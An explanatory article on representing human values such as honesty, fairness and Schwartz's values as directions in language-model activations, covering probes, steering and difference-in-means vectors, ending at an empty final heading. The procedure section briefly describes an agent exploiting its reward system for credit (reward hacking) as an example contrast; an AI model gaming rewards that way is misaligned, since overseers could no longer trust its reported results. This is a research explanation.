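# Human values and other abstract concepts as vectors in language models

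## What an embedding is and how a concept can be a direction

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and do all their computation on those lists. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have extracted vectors from these models that they label "honesty", "fairness", "security" and sometimes "human values". A vector labelled "human values" might be only the position of that phrase in the model's space, a scale for ranking texts by how strongly they express some value, or a way to shift what the model recommends when someone asks it for advice. Because the same label could fit all three, one has to know how the researchers got the vector and what happens when they use it.

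### From text to vectors

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and lower values for the rest. To write, the model picks a word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It actually works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has roughly one token per word, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

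The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, from a table learned in training. At this stage, "values" gets the same vector in "human values" as in "missing values in column B". Older systems such as word2vec (2013) use only one fixed vector per word, whatever the sentence.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token's embedding is the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model's layers update this vector. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream into another's, so by the middle of the network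 the vector at "values" depends on the "human" before it and on the sentences before that. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. People often call activations embeddings too, but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because these vectors also hold information about other tokens.

The same paper explains why researchers look for concepts in directions. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that act on it without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason for the 500th number in a vector to mean anything by itself, whereas the lengths of vectors and the angles between them stay the same under rotation.

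### Why "good" lies close to "bad"

The model learns its vectors through prediction, without being given definitions. The vectors carry meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, a regularity that linguists noticed in the 1950s and that is known as the distributional hypothesis. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates it with "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

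Word2vec turns the idea into a procedure that starts with a random vector for each word. Whenever "apricot" occurs near "jam" in the training text, the program shifts their vectors towards each other and shifts the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that appear near the same words end up with similar vectors.

Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. In an example from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" differ by only one word, so "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) points out that "love" and "hate" both belong to talk about emotion. Good and bad ideas come up in the same meetings, and honesty and deception come up in the same court reports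 and family quarrels, so looking for texts "near" honesty is an unreliable way to find it.

### Dot product, cosine similarity and projection

Judging how serious the problem is requires a measure of how near two vectors are. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … The length of a vector, written |a|, is the square root of a·a. Two quantities used throughout this research are calculated from dot products and lengths.

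- Cosine similarity is a·b / (|a||b|). It ignores length and measures only how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite).
- The projection of a vector a onto a direction d is a·d / |d|. It is a single number, the distance that a reaches along d.

In an invented two-dimensional space, "good" is (3, 4), "bad" is (4, 3) and "excellent" is (2, 6). The dot product of "good" and "bad" is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Subtracting "bad" from "good" gives (−1, 1), which has a length of about 1.41. One can project all three words onto this difference vector.

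| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity with "good" | Projection onto "good" minus "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.71 |
| good | (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| excellent | (2, 6) | 0.95 | 2.83 |

"Good" is slightly closer to "bad" than to "excellent" by cosine similarity, but the projection orders the three words as an English speaker would, from "bad" to "good" to "excellent". The good–bad direction runs diagonally between the two original dimensions rather than along either one.

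Real models behave much like the toy example. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of antonyms in several embedding models, from word2vec to a recent commercial model from OpenAI, and found much the same spread of cosine similarities in both sets. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found a similar effect in whole sentences. It compared sentences that differed by one antonym or one negation, and in every model tested their embeddings were closer together than their opposite meanings would suggest, perhaps because the remaining words were identical.

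A model's activations do contain information about whether two words are opposites. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put word pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected" and trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell antonyms from synonyms and other relations. On words that were not in its training data, the classifier identified antonym pairs with up to 98% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, and 73% in the much smaller GPT-2. Cosine similarity on the same models revealed almost nothing about these relations. A researcher who scores texts by their closeness to the word "honesty" is therefore probably measuring whether they are about honesty, so a biography of a swindler could score high.

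### A concept as a difference

Subtraction helps because it cancels what two vectors have in common. Luisto cites a definition of antonyms as words that share all their contextually relevant properties but one. If that is right, the difference between their vectors should isolate the property they don't share. The most famous example is gender. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, a 2013 paper from the word2vec project, reports that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is closest to "queen". This means king − queen and man − woman are roughly the same vector, which is a candidate for the model's version of a gender concept. Value vectors use the same subtraction, but on whole texts instead of single words.

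No single direction represents "opposite" for every pair of words, though. Luisto's review of earlier work finds that the property on which antonyms differ changes from pair to pair. Hot and cold differ on a different property than fair and unfair do, so each value needs its own contrast.

The king and queen example is also weaker than its fame suggests. The standard code prevents the program from returning any of the three input words. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy on the usual test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program returned an input word, such as "king" for "man is to king as woman is to what?" Accuracy also depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of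 analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

Newer models give cleaner results, at least on uniform sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, left the input words in and used sentences from a fixed template, such as "the actor will see the chef". Swapping one subject for another shifted one model's embeddings in nearly the same direction each time, with a cosine similarity of about 0.89 between the shifts. Texts about fairness don't follow such templates, so 0.89 is best read as a result under favorable conditions.

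The more parallel the arrows are, the better a distinction learned in one context carries over to another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a classifier that learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and then has to sort blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate on the blue shapes is about Φ(−sα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the cosine similarity between the square-minus-circle arrows for red and blue shapes, and s measures how well separated the blue squares and circles are. With s = 2, parallel arrows give about 2% errors, α = 0.5 gives 16%, and arrows at right angles give 50%, the same as guessing. Yang and colleagues find that trained networks seldom reach α = 1. Similarly, an honesty direction learned from courtroom texts carries over to family quarrels only to the extent that the honest-minus-dishonest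 arrows in the two settings are parallel.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it in measurable terms. If the hypothesis holds for a property, there is a direction along which the activations of texts with more of that property project further. Zhang and McCoy take the hypothesis to mean that an activation is the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present. They object that a plain sum loses order and roles, so it could not distinguish a doctor who lies to a patient from a patient who lies to a doctor.

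A model also has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The usual explanation for how it does this is superposition, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as directions overlapping instead of being at right angles. This overlap makes it harder to isolate the direction for one concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that happened to be in them. If all the honest speakers in the examples are also polite, the "honesty" vector will partly represent politeness.

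Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and complain that many treat it as a slogan. Some concepts are not directions (models arrange the days of the week in a circle), so the hypothesis is false if it covers every concept and almost impossible to refute if it covers only some. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, concept and data. Their best illustration is a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers that used its activations to identify pieces as black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when they identified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. A failed search for "fairness" might likewise mean that the model represents fairness differently from how the researcher defined it.

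### What a "human values" vector could be

With this in hand, the opening question has three possible answers.

The vector could be the embedding of the phrase "human values". Any model will produce one, and it reflects the words the phrase tends to appear with, such as "ethics", "society" and "AI alignment". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) observes that systems with one vector per word cannot represent phrases that mean more than their words combined, so these systems may not capture even that much. In any case, a phrase embedding has no opposite end, and it does not rank a generous act above a cruel one.

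A value vector could be a direction along which texts differ in the value they express. The evidence for such a direction is that projecting texts onto it sorts them correctly, with honest statements at one end and deceptive ones at the other. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation, meaning that the information is present in the activations and a linear method can recover it.

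It could also be a direction that changes what the model chooses. To show this, researchers have to alter the activations along the direction and find that the output changes to match. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about use. They argue that it does not follow from the claim about formation, since a model can hold information that plays no part in its answer. The best-known case of use in their survey is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the activation along that direction, the model's replies drifted towards the bridge.

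Most research on value vectors studies directions that sort texts and directions that change a model's choices. Embeddings of phrases get much less attention, although newcomers probably picture them first.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by learned weights and adds a constant to get a score for each possible label. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but this is a correlation and does not show that the model uses that information.

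A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Diera and Scherp used dictionaries with 32,768 entries. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for, and they hope each entry will stand for one recognisable thing even where the model's directions overlap. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, sparse autoencoders often do worse in practice than simpler linear methods.

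Steering means adding a direction, usually multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. In the toy space above, adding (−1, 1) to "bad" gives exactly "good".

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. In the toy space, it moves both "good" and "bad" to (3.5, 3.5), which erases the distinction between them. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction mattered, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the same information may also be stored elsewhere. Diera and Scherp ran into this problem with the relation between a word and its more general term, such as "dog" and "animal". Injecting the relevant dictionary entries into unrelated word pairs raised the share that their probe assigned to this relation by 69 percentage points, but deleting the entries from genuine pairs made the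 probe stop detecting it in only 35% of cases. They measured both effects on the probe rather than on the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers depend on those entries.

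## Saying what "human values" is to mean before measuring it

Probes and steering vectors usually start from labelled examples. Before a researcher can look for fairness in a model's activations, somebody has to decide which texts express fairness, and that takes some idea of what fairness is. Sparse autoencoders only postpone the problem, since somebody has to name the dictionary entries afterwards. Definitions of "human values" vary even more than definitions of fairness, and researchers can't choose between them by examining activations.

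Most researchers don't say what they mean by "human values" before measuring them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values they meant. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, calls missing definitions a problem because readers can't tell how the researchers understood the task.

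The exact percentages are uncertain. Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations to four influential works, most of them about training models on human preferences, so preferences were likely to dominate. They also annotated the papers themselves, and two readers of the same paper agreed only 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Still, 79% would remain a majority unless they had misread a great many papers.

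### Five readings of one text

A labeller reads this invented text: "Mara turned down a promotion abroad to look after her father, as her family had always expected. She has been miserable ever since." The label they choose depends on which of five common meanings of "human values" they have in mind.

| Reading | What the labeller looks for | Label for Mara's story |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational goals | What Mara is trying to achieve | High on benevolence and tradition, low on achievement |
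| Moral concerns | Which moral considerations matter here | Care and loyalty; her career doesn't count |
| Wellbeing | How well people's lives are going | Low for Mara, higher for her father |
| Preferences | What people choose | She prefers home to the job, or whatever raters pick |
| Endorsement on reflection | What Mara would stand by if she knew and considered everything | Unknown |

Psychologists have developed detailed theories of motivational goals and moral concerns. The concepts of wellbeing, preferences and reflection come mainly from economics and philosophy, and each is hard to label for a different reason.

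A wellbeing label suits a direction well because the label and a projection onto the direction are both single numbers. A single number also fits monism, the philosophical view that one thing, such as happiness, explains the value of everything else. But the labeller needs a rule for weighing Mara's misery against her father's comfort, and different rules will give different vectors. Economists often speak of utility instead, by which they usually mean a score that summarises what someone prefers, so utility in their sense belongs with preferences.

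Economists infer preferences from behaviour. By that standard, Mara values staying at home more than the promotion, however miserable she is. AI developers more often show raters two texts and ask which is better. They then commonly give each text a score r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a score 2 higher for A gives about 88%. These scores depend on who the raters are, but only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers, who wrote that their method aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

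On the reflective reading, people's values are what they would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking things over. The philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual one to want. This reading discounts choices people make by mistake or under pressure, which is attractive if the aim is an AI that serves people well. But Mara's story doesn't show what she would endorse on reflection. She might regret her decision or think it right despite the misery. Labellers would have to guess, and a vector built from their labels would mostly reflect those guesses.

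Labeling the same texts differently can produce different vectors from the same model. A hypothetical example has four versions of Mara's story and activations with two dimensions, one for care and one for happiness.

| Version | Activation |
|---|---|
| She stays and is content | (1, 1) |
| She stays and is miserable | (1, −1) |
| She leaves and is content | (−1, 1) |
| She leaves and is miserable | (−1, −1) |

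Suppose one researcher takes "values" to mean benevolence and another takes it to mean wellbeing. The first subtracts the average vector for the stories in which the character leaves from the average for those in which she stays, and gets (2, 0). The second subtracts the average for the stories in which she is miserable from the average for those in which she is content, and gets (0, 2), which is at right angles to the first. But if the dataset contains only the story in which she stays and is content and the one in which she leaves and is miserable, both researchers get (2, 2), and neither can tell from the data which value they have found.

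### Schwartz's circle of motivational goals

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who published his theory of basic values in 1992, defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz (2022) contrasts them with norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions or objects. If he is right, a vector for security should respond to texts about both border defence and bicycle locks.

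In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from what all people have to cope with: their biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of their groups. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same range of values into 19.

| Group | Value | Goal | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
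| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | (undivided) |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | (undivided) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | (undivided) |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
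| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

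The rows follow the order of the circle, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction. (In the ten-value version, tradition and conformity share a wedge.) People can often serve neighbouring values with one act. Achievement is next to power, for example, and personal success tends to bring authority over others. Values far apart on the circle conflict, as when a taste for novelty undermines old customs. When the values are grouped, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence.

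These oppositions are about what people can pursue in a single act. Someone can conform at work and make their own choices at weekends, and a person who cares little about conformity may not care about self-direction either. So anyone building a conformity vector has to say whether it contrasts conformity with self-direction or just with a lack of conformity.

Some familiar value words don't have their own place on the circle. Schwartz's original questionnaire measures benevolence with items such as "honest", "helpful" and "forgiving", and universalism with items such as "social justice".

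The number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, and in 1992 he called his own division of it "arbitrary". But a finer division can matter a lot. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not, so a single "security" vector would blend two concerns that predict different things. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 values in its work on language models, adding objectivity to the 19 as a fourth kind of universalism.

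Schwartz thinks the structure is close to universal even though people rank the values very differently, and samples from 67 nations support him. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought he had missed, and these fitted into the existing ten. The details are less stable; for example, benevolence and universalism swapped places in about half the samples that answered one of his questionnaires. In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) surveyed 593 students in Istanbul and found a circle, but openness to change did not show the expected conflict with the values opposite it.

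Smart and colleagues raise a more basic objection from anthropology, that a universal list misdescribes values if they get their meaning from particular situations and cultures. For comparing vectors with the theory, the four broad groups have more evidence behind them than the exact order of neighbouring values, and Schwartz and colleagues themselves warn that the values may not be evenly spaced.

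### The moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory covers only the concerns that people bring to judgements of right and wrong, so it leaves out pleasure, novelty and career success, which Schwartz's circle includes. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Care and fairness are called "individualizing" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

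The theory describes what people treat as moral issues, and doesn't address whether they are right to do so. For example, agreeing that people shouldn't do disgusting things even when nobody gets hurt raises a person's purity score. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on the binding foundations. A "morality" vector built only from texts about harm and unfairness would therefore lean towards liberals' idea of morality.

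In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality, the concern for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that psychologists have mostly studied.) A person can care about both or neither, so they are not two ends of one scale. If a company divides a bonus equally between a diligent worker and an idle one, the division is fair by equality and unfair by proportionality, and a labeller with only one category for fairness has to choose which meaning to apply. The split also means that fairness no longer fits within one of the larger groups, because Abootorabi and colleagues count equality as individualizing and proportionality as binding.

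Researchers disagree about how well the foundations apply across cultures. Atari and colleagues report that in an earlier test across 27 countries, response patterns varied so much that researchers could not meaningfully compare scores between countries. Even with a new questionnaire, they found that different foundations were influential in different cultures. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used data from 11,496 people and found that no existing model fitted the answers well. Their own model has seven foundations, with purity and loyalty each divided in two, but it keeps individualizing and binding as higher-level factors, so here too the broad grouping holds up better than the specific foundations.

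### Whether disputed concepts can have definitions

Several well-known philosophical arguments seem to cast doubt on any attempt to define values. In 1956 W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested. These concepts express approval of something with several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. People defend their own use of the concept with good arguments, knowing that others dispute it.

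Fairness fits this description, but Gallie rules out only a general method for picking the one correct use. A labeller can still apply each side's use if that side states it clearly. The disagreement over whether fairness means equality or proportionality therefore calls for two vectors with two names, neither of which should be called *the* fairness vector.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that things called by one name need not have anything in common. Board games, card games and ball games resemble each other as members of a family do, with overlapping similarities but no feature common to all of them. He added that one can still draw a boundary for a particular purpose, which is what a set of labelling instructions does.

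A concept can also have a single direction when its examples have no feature in common. Suppose a text counts as fair if it has at least two of three features: equal treatment, consistent rules and a hearing for everyone affected. If three texts each lack a different feature, all three are fair, but no feature appears in all of them. Now represent each text as a vector with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its dot product with (1, 1, 1) is the number of features it has, so this one direction separates the fair texts from the rest.

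In other families, no direction separates the members from the non-members. Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D, and texts with AB, BC or CD count as fair while texts with AC or BD do not. AB and CD together have the same features as AC and BD together, so the two pairs' projections onto any direction add up to the same total, and no direction can place both fair texts above both unfair ones. Whether fairness belongs to this kind of family is an empirical question.

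In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin set out value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. This view counts against ranking all values on a single scale, but it doesn't rule out vectors for individual values. Berlin had no objection to saying what a value is, and the lecture itself distinguishes between freedom from interference and being one's own master.

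Berlin's view that some values can't be ranked against each other counts against a single "human values" direction, because a direction gives every text a number, and numbers always have an order. A text about a merciful pardon would have to score above, below or level with one about a just punishment, even if no such ranking exists. A monist would accept the ranking. Smart and colleagues think that most alignment papers are implicitly monist, since 87% of those they read rely on maximising a utility function.

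### Pinning down the claim

Lee and colleagues turn their demand that each claim specify a model, layer, concept and dataset into a formal condition. Slightly simplified, it requires weights W and a constant b for which

E[ ℓ(W·emb(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε, averaged over texts x drawn from the chosen data.

Here emb(x) is the model's activation for text x at the chosen layer, y(x) is the correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and ε is the average penalty the researcher will tolerate. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the condition is that some linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Each of the five readings of Mara's story is a different choice of y.

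The Othello model described earlier shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of y. At the fourth of the model's seven layers, probes sorted pieces into "mine" and "yours" almost perfectly, but probes for black and white did much worse. The two labels differ because the players take turns, so a piece that keeps its colour switches between "mine" and "yours" with each move.

Following the Othello example also carries a risk, because a researcher who may redefine the feature after every failure will eventually find a definition that works. The rules of Othello determine whose piece is whose, so anyone can check the labels, but there is no comparable way to check whether a text is fair. It is therefore safer to write down the definition of a value first and test it on texts that were not used to choose it.

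Two studies can also use the same word for different features. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one team studied by turning "king" into "queen" and another by looking for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

A specific claim about a human value might be that a linear probe at layer 15 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B agrees at least 90% of the time with trained annotators who apply the 2012 definition of "universalism: concern" to English letters to advice columns. This claim is much narrower than "language models understand fairness", and it doesn't extend to other models or even other layers of the same model, but an experiment could show it to be false.

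### Five tests for a value vector

Once the definition is fixed, a researcher can test whether a vector matches its label. Accuracy on the original examples is not enough, and the following tests are harder to pass by accident.

- The vector should be reproducible. Abootorabi and colleagues recomputed theirs from a fresh set of 200 examples per value, and again after paraphrasing every question and answer. If a vector swings round when the examples change, it reflects the examples more than the value.
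- It should be general, which means that it sorts kinds of text that were absent when the researcher built it.
- It should be specific to the value. A benevolence vector should give Mara about the same score whether she stays and is content or stays and is miserable, and it shouldn't respond to politeness or length.
- It should be causally effective if the claim is that the model uses the value. Steering or ablation should then change the model's answers in the way the definition predicts.
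- It should be sensibly related to vectors for other values. What is sensible depends on the reading: Schwartz's theory predicts a whole circle, the moral foundations only two families, and a single scale of wellbeing no neighbours at all. Overlapping labels can fake a good result here. If annotators mark the same texts as both benevolent and universalist, the two vectors will come out close together almost regardless of how the model represents those values. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on texts with only one label.

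## Building a vector for a value from example texts

The two researchers in Mara's example used difference in means, a common way to build a value vector, when they subtracted averages over versions of her story. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 1,036 concepts, including honesty, compassion and several of Schwartz's values, and shows how it works and how reliable it is.

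### The procedure

1. Name the concept and its opposite, and describe the contrast in a sentence or two. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the description has one agent working towards the intended objective while another exploits the reward system for credit.
2. Write matched texts. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model invent a situation and then write two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and a similar course of events, so that these cancel in the subtraction.
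3. Run each text through the model under study, which need not be the model that wrote it, and record every token's activation at every layer.
4. Average over the tokens of each text. Scherbakov and colleagues leave out the first 50. Early in a story, the model has little evidence of whether the character will lie.
5. Average over all the texts on each side and subtract one average from the other.
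6. Normalise the result by dividing it by its length, so that only the direction remains.
7. Choose a layer, usually by checking which layer's vector best separates texts that played no part in building it. The best layers for this were near the middle: 22 of 36 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 14 of 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 22 of 42 in Google's Gemma 2 9B.

As a formula, the vector at a given layer is

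v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ = (1/N) Σₓ (1/Tₓ) Σₜ h(x, t).

Here h(x, t) is the activation at token t of text x, Tₓ is the number of tokens counted in that text, and N is the number of texts on that side. Averaging within each text first gives long and short stories equal weight.

### One label, two directions

Suppose a model's activations have three dimensions and average (2, 1, 0) on honest texts and (0, 1, 1) on deceptive texts. The honesty vector is the difference, (2, 0, −1). Its middle number is 0 because the two averages are the same in that dimension. Dividing the vector by its length, √5, gives the unit vector (0.89, 0, −0.45).

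A second researcher uses the same honest texts but contrasts them with texts in which someone tactfully keeps an unwelcome truth to themselves. The tactful texts average (1, 2, 0), so the second researcher's vector is (1, −1, 0). Its cosine similarity to the first researcher's vector is 2/(√5 × √2), or 0.63, an angle of about 51 degrees. Both researchers could publish their result as "the honesty vector", but the two vectors rank texts differently.

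| Average text | Projection onto honest minus deceptive | Projection onto honest minus silent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.79 | 0.71 |
| Tactfully silent | 0.89 | −0.71 |
| Deceptive | −0.45 | −0.71 |

Contrasting honest texts with deceptive ones gives an honesty vector on which tactful silence scores closer to honesty than to lying. If the honest texts are instead contrasted with texts in which someone stays silent, lying and tactful silence get the same score, so anyone using that vector as a lie detector would also flag tactful silence.

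The label "honesty" therefore doesn't determine a single direction, and Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a concept paired with its opposite. Abootorabi and colleagues instead compare answers that align with a value to value-neutral answers to the same question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compares two responses to the same dilemma, one that strongly expresses a Schwartz value and one that does not. These vectors don't require anyone to choose an opposite for a value such as tradition, but they may also capture other features that value-laden answers share and neutral ones lack, such as a moralising tone.

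One can also compare a concept with the average of many others, as Anthropic did to build its emotion vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues adapted Anthropic's story-based method but object to this comparison. They argue that because most of the other emotions are negative, a "calm" vector built this way mostly separates pleasant from unpleasant feelings, and that it shifts whenever the list of emotions changes.

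### Two million stories

Researchers had applied difference in means to only a few concepts at a time because they collected matched texts by hand. Scherbakov and colleagues instead had two models each write a story for both sides of every concept pair, in every combination of five languages, ten genres (such as diaries, fables and memos) and ten situations. This produced 1,000 stories per side and 2,072,000 in total, and cost about $500. The pairs include 19 on truthfulness and deception, ten on moral foundations and six on Schwartz's values. They then ran the stories through three models of similar size, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

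To find out how many stories a vector needs, the team measured how well the vector classifies new stories and how closely two vectors for the same pair match when built from different stories. The first measure is the probability that a random new story from the concept's side projects further along the vector than a random one from the opposite side (0.5 is chance). The second is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

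| Stories per side | Classification | Agreement between two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (half the set) | not compared | 0.994–0.995 |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models' medians. Eight stories per side are enough to build a vector that sorts new stories fairly well, but two such vectors are further apart than the two honesty vectors in the toy example.

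A simple model of noise explains how both can be true. Each vector is the true difference plus noise from the particular stories, and the noise shrinks as the number of stories n grows. The expected agreement is then about 1/(1 + k/n), where k is the squared length of the noise from a single story per side, divided by the squared length of the true difference. An agreement of 0.39–0.47 at n = 8 implies a k of roughly 9 to 12.5, which predicts 0.91–0.93 at n = 128, the same as the measured range. With eight stories, then, the noise is slightly longer than the true difference. It does little harm to the classification because activations have thousands of dimensions, so noise in a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever distinguishes a new honest story from a new deceptive one.

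For 500 stories, the same formula predicts an agreement of only about 0.98. The measured agreement was higher, probably because the team kept each story with its matched partner in that comparison but drew the two sides independently in the smaller samples. Matching seems to remove much of the noise.

A vector that classifies texts well is therefore not necessarily accurate enough for comparing angles. If vectors for benevolence and universalism are built from a handful of examples, the angle between them will mostly reflect noise. Values also need more examples than most concepts. The pairs egoism–altruism, truthfulness–lying and loyalty–betrayal were among the slowest 5% to settle in all three models as examples were added. Pairs settled more slowly when the stories on their two sides used similar words, and a truthful character and a liar can talk about the same things in similar words.

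The full vectors transferred well within the collection. Vectors built without any stories from a given language, genre or story-writing model still classified the omitted stories with a median score of at least 0.993. The vectors also changed little depending on whether the stories were presented as plain text or as part of a chat, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98 between formats. Vectors for style, such as verbosity, changed most, while the comforting–tormenting vector hardly changed.

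As a harder test, the team ranked 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from web pages by how strongly some of their words pointed along each vector, and kept the top 128 for each side. The language model gpt-oss-120b then judged whether the highlighted phrases expressed the concept. It confirmed at least one example for every pair in every model, and at least 16 for about 99% of pairs. This is good evidence that the vectors respond to more than synthetic fiction. However, only about half of the top-ranked texts contained a confirmed phrase, and the judge was told which side each phrase was supposed to express. The ranking also doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed.

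The team also steered the models' answers to neutral prompts. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, with criteria adapted from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 1, 1 and 2 got 1.2. At the best settings, the average overall scores were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. When steered towards hate, Qwen answered a question about whether homework helps children by calling it "a harmful practice". At the highest steering strength, 47% of Qwen's answers steered towards the opposite side were badly repetitive, compared with 2% of Gemma's.

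The vectors are also arranged similarly in all three models. The team could not compare directions from different models number by number, so it compared each concept's list of cosine similarities to the other 1,035 concepts. The median rank correlation between two models' lists for the same concept was 0.987. Some of this agreement may come from the stories, since the team used the same ones for all three models.

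### What synthetic stories build in

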